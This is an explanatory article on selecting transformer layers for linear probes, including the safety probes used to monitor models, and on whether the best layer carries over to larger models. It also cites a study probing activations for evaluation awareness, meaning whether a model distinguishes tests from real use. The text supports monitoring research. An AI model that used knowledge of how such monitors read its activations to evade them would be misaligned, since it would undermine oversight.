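# Choosing the layer at which to probe a transformer, and whether the choice carries over to larger models

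## What does it mean to probe a layer, and how can layers be compared between models?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers, about two dozen in small models and 80 or more in large ones. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs. They often contain information that never appears in the model's output, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one such attribute from the activations, without changing the model. Safety teams use probes to monitor models in real time because a probe needs almost no computation compared with running the model.

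Most probes take their input from a single layer, which someone has to choose. Trying every layer shows which works best for one model and one attribute, but repeating the search for each new model is tedious. A common shortcut is to use the same fraction of the depth in every model, such as two thirds of the way up. Judging that shortcut requires defining what a layer is and what counts as "the same" layer in a model of another size.

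### Layers and the residual stream

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a feedforward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in a form that comes to this, where h(l) is a token's vector after l layers:

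a = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m = Feedforward(Norm(h(l) + a))

h(l + 1) = h(l) + a + m

"Norm" rescales a vector to a standard size before the next operation uses it. The starting point, h(0), is the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for each token before any layer has acted. After the last layer, L, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix to produce a score for every possible next token. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, prints the sum without the normalisation and warns that this short form is only schematic.

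Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream. It is the sum of the embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from this channel and adds its result back.

The residual stream has the same width at every layer of a model, so the same kind of probe can be used at each one. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. A concept that a probe can find after layer 20 will usually still be there after layer 21. Neighbouring layers therefore tend to give similar probe scores, and when several are close, noise can decide which layer scores highest.

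### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image networks and compared the probes to thermometers, placed at many points at once and without effect on the thing they measure. For a yes-or-no attribute, a probe computes one score from the activation vector h:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. There are two common ways to find w.

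One is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. Because the problem is convex, the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) train their single-layer probes this way, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. One of their tasks is to tell true statements from false ones, with pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the probe has 3,584 weights.

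The alternative is to subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and use the difference as w. This requires no search or tuning and can work with few examples. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) builds probes this way from 203 pairs of prompts to find out whether a model's activations separate tests from real use. Unlike logistic regression, the method cannot learn to discount activation values that vary for reasons unrelated to the label.

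As a toy example, suppose each activation has two numbers. Three true statements give (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), and three false ones give (1, 4), (−1, 1) and (−3, 1). The means are (2, 2) for the true statements and (−1, 2) for the false ones, and subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 0). Scaling this to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0), so each statement's score is the first number of its activation, which is 4, 2 and 0 for the true statements and 1, −1 and −3 for the false ones.

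The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs. The true statement scores higher in eight of them, and in the ninth it scores 0 while the false one scores 1, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. Wu and Wei prefer to report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.11 here. In practice, the scored examples must be different from those used to produce w.

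A text has many tokens, each with its own residual stream, but the probe takes one input. Before probing a layer, researchers therefore have to choose a readout, which is a way of turning many vectors into one input. Wu and Wei take the last token of the prompt, while Manek scores every token and averages the scores.

### Why the layer matters

Alain and Bengio explain that a linear probe measures whether information is in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, not how much information a layer contains. Layers keep changing that form, so the choice of layer matters. The amount of information about the input, taken over the whole text, cannot increase from one layer to a later one, as they also note, because the later layer computes everything from the earlier one's output.

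A second reason applies when the probe reads the last token. In Wu and Wei's set-up for Qwen2.5, that token is a line break following the marker for the assistant's turn. It is the same after every statement, so its embedding contains no information about the statement. Any such information at that position must arrive through attention, which takes some layers.

In ResNet-50, the main image classifier that Alain and Bengio probed, the last layer was the best one to probe. Probe error (the share of wrong answers) fell from 0.94 near the input to 0.31 at the end, with almost no reversals. The network had been trained to predict the same classes as the probes, which pushed its last layer towards making those classes easy to read. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so nothing pushes its last layer towards making truth or harmfulness easy to read.

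To find the best layer, researchers run a layer sweep. They run the model once over the labelled texts, save the activations at every layer, then train and score one probe per layer. The scores form a curve over the L layers, and its highest point marks the best layer for that model, attribute and dataset. Wu and Wei ran such sweeps on all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, with 100,000 labelled statements each. Right after the first layer, the probes were close to guessing, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48. In all seven models, the error then fell to a minimum in the later part of the network and rose again before the end.

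A single sweep takes little computation, but a large study needs many of them. For their main experiments, Wu and Wei combined 20 models, six datasets, ten training-set sizes, three random seeds and eight penalty strengths. They read most of the models at only five depths, which still comes to more than 140,000 fitted probes. Reading all 80 layers of the largest model would have required sixteen times as many fits for that model. So even this large study used depths fixed in advance, at fractions of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0.

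### Which layer is "layer 18"?

A layer number must be clearly defined before it can be carried from one model to another, and software libraries define it differently. TransformerLens, a library for studying the insides of language models, counts blocks (its word for layers) from 0, so its block 18 is the nineteenth layer. Its documentation page *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also lists three places to take the residual stream at each block: before the block, after attention, and after the whole block. According to *Model outputs*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used library for running open models, the list of hidden states has one entry for the embedding and then one for each layer. A model with L layers therefore has L + 1 entries, and entry 18, counting from 0, is the residual stream after eighteen layers.

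Without further detail, "layer 18" in a paper may mean the residual stream after 17 layers (counting from 1, taken before the block), after 18, or after 19 (counting from 0, taken after the block). Some researchers also probe points inside a block, so the label could refer to one of those too.

An off-by-one error in the layer number rarely does much harm in the middle of a network, but at either end it can change what a result means. Manek counts layers from 1 but takes the activation before the block. The paper's best relative depth for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which has 48 layers, is 0.021, or layer 1. Taken literally, this activation is the embedding, which no layer has processed yet, so a strong signal there would reflect which words the prompts contain rather than early processing. At the other end, Hugging Face warns that the last entry in its list of hidden states does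 not always match the model's final hidden state, since some models normalise that state before returning it. Anyone who compares the last layer with the one before it should check that both activations were taken before normalisation, or both after.

Relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the whole stack, is also calculated in two ways. Manek divides the layer number by the number of layers, L. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, count from 0, multiply the desired fraction by L − 1 and round down. The eighteenth of 28 layers is therefore at 18/28 = 0.643 by Manek's method and 17/27 = 0.630 by the other. This small difference can make a published number hard to trace. Manek reports 0.560 for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, but dividing by 28 gives 0.536 for layer 15 and 0.571 for layer 16. Fifteen divided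 by 27 does round to 0.56, so Manek may have divided by L − 1 here, or the number may be a typing error.

The clearest convention is to number layers from 1, read the residual stream after each layer, and divide the layer number by the total number of layers, L, to get a relative depth. The embedding is then at depth 0, the output of the last layer is at depth 1, and "layer 18" means the residual stream after eighteen layers. Layer numbers in the examples below follow this convention.

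### Three ways to carry a layer to another model

Suppose a sweep on a model with L1 layers has found a good layer, l1, and someone wants to probe a model with L2 layers without another sweep. There are three obvious candidates for the new layer, l2:

- same index: l2 = l1
- same relative depth: l2 = l1 × L2 / L1, rounded to a whole layer
- same distance from the end: l2 = L2 − (L1 − l1)

Wu and Wei's truth probe did best at layer 18 of 28 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Three ways of matching that layer to one of the 80 in Qwen2.5-72B give different results. Keeping the same index gives layer 18, which is less than a quarter of the way up. Keeping the same relative depth gives layer 51 (18 × 80 / 28 ≈ 51.4). Keeping the same number of layers above it, ten, gives layer 70. In Wu and Wei's sweep of the 72B model, the best layer was 64, which differs from all three.

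The three ways of matching layers differ in where they place the 52 extra layers. Keeping the index puts all of them after the probed layer, which would be right if the larger model needed the same number of layers as the small one to compute whether a statement is true, and used the rest for something else. Keeping the distance from the end puts all 52 before the probed layer, which would be right if only the final steps, which prepare the next token, took a fixed number of layers. Keeping the relative depth puts 33 before and 19 after, which would be right if the larger model did the same work in finer steps throughout. Experiments can test which of these assumptions about how networks grow is correct.

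Matching layers by relative depth also magnifies counting mistakes. An error of one layer in the 28-layer model becomes an error of almost three layers in the 80-layer model, because the layer number is multiplied by 80/28.

### A larger model is not always a deeper one

All three rules use the number of layers and ignore the number of parameters, and people easily confuse the two. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists the layer count of each model. The table below shows these counts and the layer each rule gives, starting from layer 18 of the 1.5B model.

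| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Same index | Same relative depth | Same distance from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 3B | 36 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| 7B | 28 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 14B | 48 | 18 | 31 | 38 |
| 32B | 64 | 18 | 41 | 54 |
| 72B | 80 | 18 | 51 | 70 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count grows about 150-fold and the number of layers a little more than threefold. Most of the growth is in width, the length of the residual stream vector. The number of layers does not always increase with model size. The 7B model has eight fewer layers than the 3B model but is wider, at 3,584 against 2,048 according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The same-index rule can therefore fail between these two models, since a probe at layer 30 of the 3B model's 36 layers has no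 counterpart among the 7B model's 28.

The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, so all three rules pick the same layer, and a probe that transfers well between them is not evidence for any one rule over the others. If the best layer differs between those two models, none of the rules can explain it. The rules do pick different layers for two models in the newer Qwen3 family. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that the 14B and 32B models have the same width, 5,120, but 40 and 64 layers. Layer 26 of the 14B model would correspond to layer 26, 42 or 50 of the 32B model, depending on the rule, and a single sweep of the 32B model could show which of the three is closest to the best layer.

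## Why might the same fraction of depth do the same work in small and large models?

The relative-depth rule assumes that a deeper model does the same work as a shallow one but spreads it over more layers (the stretching hypothesis). The main alternative is that the extra layers do something new, which would favour the same-index rule.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a network might use its layers. In "compositional assembly", each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before, so the early layers of different models should match by layer number. In "procedural assembly", the layers follow a smooth path from input to output, and extra layers divide the path into smaller steps. In "ensemble averaging", many layers approximate the same change and their errors partly cancel, so extra layers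 give a better average. Each layer should change the residual stream less in a deeper model under procedural assembly and ensemble averaging, but there is no reason to expect this under compositional assembly.

Liu and colleagues measured the angle between each token's vector before and after every layer in Pythia, a family of open research models in many sizes. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers, so in a model twice as deep, each of these layers turned the vector about half as far. But the first and last layers turned the vector by close to 90 degrees in the 410-million-parameter model, and by similarly large angles in deeper ones.

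Successive changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, whereas on a smooth path each would point roughly the same way as the one before. Liu and colleagues therefore favour ensemble averaging, and they found support for it in toy experiments that trained shallow networks to imitate a much deeper one. When the deep network repeated the same layer, which produces a smooth path, the imitation error eventually fell roughly as the inverse cube of depth. When its layers were independent, the error fell in inverse proportion to depth. For language models, a fit to about 200 published training results gave an exponent of 1.2 (plus or minus 0.3), much closer to inverse proportion than to an inverse cube.

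Averaging can't describe the whole stack, since layer 5 and layer 60 do different things. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions, and that adding layers enlarges every group in proportion. The borders between groups would then stay at the same fractions of depth, as the relative-depth rule requires. In Pythia-12B, for example, an earlier group of layers retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group extracts "Seattle". They illustrate the groups only in this model, so the example doesn't show whether groups grow in proportion as models get deeper.

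### A change near the middle of the network

Csordás and colleagues looked closely at what the layers do in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 of them. Most of their measurements use ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They began with how much each layer adds to the residual stream. A layer that receives the vector h adds a + m to it (the outputs of attention and of the feedforward network), so its relative contribution is

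‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. This ratio holds fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle and rises again in the last few layers.

They also measured the direction of each contribution, using the cosine similarity between a + m and h. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A negative value means the layer removes some of what the stream already contains, and a positive value means the layer strengthens it. The values are positive for a short stretch near the input, then negative in most layers of the first half. They turn positive again near the middle, at about the same place as the drop in size.

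Next came tests in which they skipped a layer. Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with one layer passing its input on unchanged. If a later layer adds d in the normal run and d′ in the altered run, the effect of the skip on that layer is

‖d − d′‖ / ‖d‖

They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because some layers may matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the second half changed what later layers added much less, but it affected the model's output about as much as skipping one in the first half. The later layers therefore matter for the prediction but depend little on each other's outputs.

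A variant of the test skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. So later tokens draw mostly on what the first half computed for earlier tokens.

Csordás and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer's activations to get an early prediction of the next token. These predictions also start to approach the final one near the middle of the network. The researchers interpret this to mean that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, and the second half refines the prediction of the next token.

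A border like this supports the relative-depth rule only if it falls at the same fraction of depth in other models. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 show the same drop near the middle. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly build on one another, and the model starts to combine information from earlier tokens only at about layer 40 of 64.

### Matching the layers of two models

A direct test of stretching has to compare models. Csordás and colleagues took Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, with 48. Both split text into the same tokens, so their vectors can be paired token by token. For every layer i of the small model and every layer j of the large one, they trained a linear map F to predict the large model's vector from the small model's, and measured the relative error:

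error(i, j) = ‖h14B(j) − F(h1.5B(i))‖ / ‖h14B(j)‖

That meant 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps and 80 days of work for one graphics processor.

Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth in the smaller model and the 14B model predict each other best, forming a diagonal from the first layers of both models to the last layers of both. If the 14B model used its 20 extra layers for new kinds of computation, only about 28 of its layers should be easy to predict. Some ranges of layers are still easier to predict than others.

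This evidence comes from only one pair of models, which the paper lists as a limitation. Csordás and colleagues chose the pair because both models fit on a single graphics card and differ more in depth than the Qwen 3 models that would have fit. A diagonal on a chart of errors is also a coarse result, because a line that bends gently near its ends would look much the same, and that bend could matter to someone choosing a layer.

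Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared far more pairs of models, using a method that needs less computation. They gave the same 2,048 web texts to 24 open models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and took the last token's vector after each layer. For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar vectors at that layer. The score for two layers from different models is the average share of the ten neighbours that appear in both lists. Two random lists would share about 0.5% of their entries. The method needs no training and works even if the models differ in width or split text differently.

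For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. At layer 30 of the Llama model, the ten neighbours were all different texts, and six of those were also neighbours at layer 40 of the Gemma model. So the neighbours change a lot within a model, but in a similar order in both. Wolfram and Schein found this diagonal pattern in every pair of models, and report that the best-matching layers are always close to the same relative depth.

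Their significance test is weaker evidence for relative depth than it looks. It compares the scores inside a band around the diagonal with the scores outside it, and the band is wide when the models differ in depth. One edge of the band pairs layers with the same index, the other pairs layers at the same distance from the end, and relative depth falls in between. For an 80-layer model and a 32-layer one, the band pairs each layer of the smaller model with 49 layers of the larger, so matches that followed any of the three rules would pass the test. The case for relative depth therefore depends on where the best matches fall, and even the ice-climbing example is only roughly proportional: layer 10 of 32 is at 0.31, and layer 20 of 42 is at 0.48.

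Commercial models also differ in width and training data, so a comparison between them can't isolate depth. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained small transformers with different numbers of layers on the same artificial data, two invented languages that share their deeper grammar but use different symbols. The best possible prediction of the next symbol takes a known number of steps, seven in their main set-up: three to work out the structure behind the symbols so far, and four to turn that structure into a predicted symbol.

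In Doshi and colleagues' transformer, sentences with the same meaning in the two languages had the most similar representations in the middle layers. When they gave the transformer more layers than it needed, the curve of similarity by layer kept its shape and stretched over the extra depth. This is the cleanest evidence that depth itself causes the stretching, though it comes from tiny models and a very simple kind of language.

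### The first and last steps may not stretch

Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers) and found that the early layers correspond almost one to one, while the larger model's extra layers fall mostly in the middle. They say that this near one-to-one match generally holds for the first 15 to 20 layers. Taken literally, that would pair layer 15 of Mistral-7B, at a relative depth of 0.47, with layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B, at 0.19. This seems inconsistent with the near-proportional matches they report overall, but it does suggest that the number of early layers grows less with model depth than the number of later ones.

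One early job that takes no more layers in larger models is combining the tokens of a split word. A model may receive "table" as two tokens, "ta" and "ble", and has to combine them before it can use the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located this step by copying activations from runs where the model combined the tokens correctly into runs where it failed. For two-token words, Llama 2 7B does most of this work in its second layer.

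Across twelve models from eight families, the job took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding (the usual way for current models to represent word order) and five to ten in older models that learn a vector for each position. The number of layers or parameters did not separate the two groups. A probe for something computed at this stage should keep the same layer number in a larger model, and the relative-depth rule would place it too high in a deep model.

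At the other end of the network, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated many of Csordás and colleagues' measurements on four sizes of Qwen2.5. They reduced each curve to a single layer, using three measures:

- cosine change: where the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the residual stream turns from negative to positive
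- halfway point: where the difference between the logit-lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum (they use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are)
- top-5 overlap: where the share of the model's final five likeliest tokens that also appear in the logit lens's top five first exceeds 0.3

The table gives their HellaSwag results for the Instruct models, the versions trained to follow instructions. HellaSwag is a test of everyday language understanding. Relative depths are in brackets.

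| Model | Layers | Cosine change | Halfway point | Layers left after it | Top-5 overlap | Layers left after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 (0.61) | 22 (0.79) | 6 | 24 (0.86) | 4 |
| 7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 26 (0.93) | 2 | 27 (0.96) | 1 |
| 14B | 48 | 28 (0.58) | 41 (0.85) | 7 | 46 (0.96) | 2 |
| 32B | 64 | 44 (0.69) | 61 (0.95) | 3 | 62 (0.97) | 2 |

The cosine change stays at a roughly stable fraction of depth, as the stretching hypothesis predicts. Hu and colleagues tested twelve models on three datasets, and 35 of the 36 fractions lie between 0.56 and 0.75. That range is wide enough to span layers 36 to 48 in a 64-layer model.

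The halfway point behaves differently. If it had stayed at 0.79 of the depth, the 32B model would have had about 14 layers left after it, but there were only three. On the two maths datasets, the Instruct models had between two and six layers left, and again the number did not appear to grow in proportion to depth. We would expect this if the last part of the conversion into output words took a handful of layers in any model. Hu and colleagues describe only a mild rise in the fraction for larger models and treat the overall picture as stable, but the difference between 14 layers and three matters when placing a probe.

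The numbers are noisy, though. The 1.5B and 7B models are equally deep, yet their halfway points on HellaSwag are four layers apart. For one 1.5B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the halfway point is layer 2 on GSM8K and layers 21 and 25 on the other datasets. Hu and colleagues warn that the logit-lens measures are unstable.

Two other studies suggest that the conversion as a whole does spread over more layers in deeper models. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular next tokens, in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. These neurons appear about halfway through the layers, are most numerous near 85% of the depth, and then give way to neurons that suppress tokens.

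In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about family relations that ended just before a word such as "daughter". Around two thirds of the way through the layers, the logit lens began to give high probability to words for relatives. The exact fraction differed between model families but was consistent within each one, even though the GPT-2 models, for example, range from 12 to 48 layers. If the conversion into a next-word prediction took a fixed number of layers, it would have begun at a later fraction of depth in the deeper models.

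The results are consistent if they concern different steps. Shifting the prediction towards the right kind of word may take a fixed share of the depth, while finalising the exact probabilities may take a fixed number of layers. Curth and colleagues found that the probability of family words dips in the last layers of almost every model, which suggests a separate final adjustment. They also criticise Hu and colleagues for averaging over many answer tokens, which could hide differences between easy and hard inputs. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, answers emerged several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones.

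Doshi and colleagues show how training could produce a last step that takes a fixed number of layers. Some of their transformers learned a shortcut in which the final layer does all four steps of turning structure into a symbol. A sentence and its translation then looked most alike in the second-to-last layer instead of the middle. Training on sentences that mixed the two languages, or on grammars with varied sentence structure, pushed the models back towards the gradual method, which spreads the steps across layers. Natural language also has varied sentence structure, so they expect real models to use the gradual method.

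Fixed steps at both ends would change where a layer should go in a larger model. Suppose, for illustration, that the first four and last four layers do fixed jobs in every model and that everything in between stretches. A middle layer l1 of a model with L1 layers then corresponds to this layer of a model with L2 layers:

l2 = 4 + (l1 − 4) × (L2 − 8) / (L1 − 8)

The table shows the difference this makes between a 28-layer model and an 80-layer one.

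| Layer in the 28-layer model | Same relative depth | Fixed ends, stretched middle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 14 | 40 | 40 |
| 18 | 51 | 54 |
| 22 | 63 | 69 |
| 26 | 74 | 78 |

The two methods agree at the midpoint and differ by up to seven layers towards the ends. In a larger model, a probe for something tied to the output, such as the model's next word, should stay the same number of layers from the end, while a probe for something the model works out in its middle layers should stay at roughly the same fraction of depth.

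### Similar layers need not share a best layer

All of this evidence concerns layers as a whole, but the relative-depth rule requires the probe score for one particular concept to peak at the same fraction of depth in each model. A linear map or a list of neighbours reflects whatever varies most in the activations, and the concept may be a small part of that. If truth accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length, a map that misses it completely can still have a relative error of only 0.1. In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, many of the shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Two layers can be similar in such features but differ in how clearly they represent truth.

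The match also depends on the text. When Wolfram and Schein replaced the web texts with random strings of characters, the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers all looked alike because they grouped strings by their last few characters. The base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts that contained instructions. Safety probes are often used on such prompts.

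A larger model may also learn a concept better than a small one, or use it differently. Either could change which layer is best to probe, even if the rest of the computation stretched evenly. Wu and Wei's truth probe did best at layer 64 of Qwen2.5-72B, but scaling up the 1.5B model's best layer predicts layer 51 by relative depth and layer 54 with fixed ends. Unless the probe's scores are nearly flat between those layers and layer 64, stretching alone does not explain the difference.

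## Why do middle and later layers often represent abstract attributes best?

The best layer for probing an abstract attribute is often in the middle or later part of the network and rarely at either end. The usual explanation divides the network into three stages. In the first few layers, a token's vector mostly contains information about the word itself, because attention has added little from other tokens. In the middle, attention and the feedforward networks combine information from many tokens, so the vector can reflect properties of a whole sentence or text, such as its tone. The last layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token, and information that doesn't affect this prediction becomes harder to read.

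On this account, an attribute that depends on how words combine, such as whether a statement is true, should be hard to decode from layers near the input, easiest in the middle or somewhat later, and harder again at the end. Researchers often call such attributes abstract, but they use the word in several senses, and the evidence depends on which sense they mean.

### Word-level information in the early layers

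The idea of stages goes back to work on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that its layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, from parts of speech up to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Niu, Lu and Penn challenged this in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022). They found stronger regularities with a probe that also took account of token position, training round and random seed, and they doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

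In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear classifiers on every layer of 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The classifiers identified a word's lemma (its dictionary form, so "walked" counts as "walk") and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural). Lemma accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and then declined, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in one BERT-like model. Inflection accuracy stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in every layer for most of the six languages they tested.

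The decline for lemmas fits the three-stage account. But inflection is also a property of a single word, and it stays readable through the last layer. One possible reason is that a model needs the current word's grammatical form to predict what can follow it. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since there are thousands of lemmas and only a few inflections. When Li and Subramani replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, lemma accuracy fell less, so the later layers still contain some lemma information that a linear classifier can't extract.

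Grammar that depends on several words follows a different pattern. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) probed a model on Greek sentences whose type becomes clear only at a relative clause. On tokens before the clause, the probe was at chance in every layer because the model hadn't yet seen the words that determine the type. On tokens after the clause, it was above chance from the early layers, did best in the middle ones and fell back towards chance in the last few. The three-stage account predicts this rise and fall, although most people would class the attribute as syntax and expect to find it early.

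Evidence that layers generally encode grammar before meaning is mixed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes this order as the emerging consensus but confirms it only in part. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) examined vector geometry, without training probes, in GPT-2 and in modern Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. In early layers, grammatical words are separated from words that carry meaning, and this separation weakens with depth. The paper treats this as a sign that early layers encode syntax, and says only that later layers hint at semantics.

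### Middle layers compared with the last layer

The claim that middle layers beat the last one has broader support. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a model's activations to classify texts, group them by similarity or rank them by relevance. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which has stacked layers but isn't a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

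Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. To measure it, they take the vectors of all tokens in a text and calculate how much of their total squared length lies along each independent direction. If the shares are p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is

S = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + …)

With four tokens and four directions that each have a share of 0.25, S is 1.39. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, S is 0.17, and the vectors lie almost on a single line.

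In Pythia and Mamba, which both predict the next token, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Image models that predict the next piece of a picture show the same dip, so Skean and colleagues think the training objective causes it, whatever the type of data. In their interpretation, the middle layers discard low-level noise while keeping the information needed for the tasks, and the last layer specialises too much in prediction.

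Compression can't be the whole explanation, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last layer even though its entropy changes much less from layer to layer. Specialisation for the training task would explain both cases. Comparing the best of many intermediate layers with the last layer alone also slightly favours the intermediate layers, even if all layers are equally good.

The size of the gains may not carry over to linear probes. Tasks that group or rank texts compare whole vectors, so variation unrelated to the task can lower a layer's score. A trained probe can learn to ignore much of that variation. An average over 32 tasks also doesn't show which layer makes any single attribute easiest to read.

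### Do harder concepts need deeper layers?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, tried to explain the differences between attributes by difficulty. They trained a linear probe on every layer of nine Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 18 to 40 layers. Their nine datasets cover facts, emotion and reasoning. They ranked the datasets' difficulty by how often another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered correctly when given each example as a yes-or-no question. The table runs from the easiest dataset to the hardest.

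| Dataset | Question | Accuracy when asked | Probe accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is this film review positive? | 0.94 | Rises in the middle |
| STSA | Is this sentence positive? | 0.90 | Rises in the middle |
| Cities | Is this statement about a city true? | 0.77 | Rises sharply, then stays near 1 |
| HateEval | Is this hate speech? | 0.76 | Levels off early, at up to 0.8 |
| StrategyQA | Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | Peaks in the middle, rarely above 0.7 |
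| Sarcasm | Is this headline sarcastic? | 0.66 | Rises in the middle |
| CommonClaim | Is this common claim true? | 0.56 | Levels off early |
| Counterfact | Is this factual statement true? | 0.53 | Rises late and stays fairly low |
| Coinflip | Is the coin still heads up? | 0.51 | Peaks in the middle |

Jin and colleagues conclude that simple concepts appear in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. Their results support this only loosely. CommonClaim is the third-hardest dataset, yet its curve levels off earlier than that of IMDb, the easiest. The two reasoning datasets peak in the middle layers, not later than the rest. Counterfact is the only clear case of a hard dataset that needs deeper layers.

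Part of the argument is also circular. Besides the accuracy ranking, Jin and colleagues call a dataset easy if probes do well on it in the early or middle layers, and complex if probes need deeper layers or fail, so complex datasets need deeper layers by definition. An early plateau in accuracy may mean either that the model computes the answer in its early layers or that no layer adds much to what the individual words reveal.

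Their measure of when accuracy "jumps" makes models of different depths hard to compare. It marks the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. Suppose accuracy climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 over six layers of a 24-layer model, increasing by the same ratio at each layer. Each layer then improves on the last by 10.3%, so the first of the six counts as a jump. A 48-layer model that makes the same climb over the same fraction of its depth takes twelve layers and improves by 5% at each, so none of them counts as a jump.

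A similar problem affects their comparison of model sizes. Where accuracy rises strongly, larger models in a family tended to "converge" (level off) at an earlier fraction of their depth. Jin and colleagues suggest that these models grasp a concept sooner. But the test for convergence is a change of less than 3% from one layer to the next, and a deeper model could pass it sooner just because it changes less at each layer. The printed formula picks the last such layer, which on a flat curve would be near the end of the network, so the reported values probably follow some other rule. There were also exceptions in the Qwen family, where larger models converged later on Coinflip and in no regular order on IMDb.

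### Concrete and abstract properties of words

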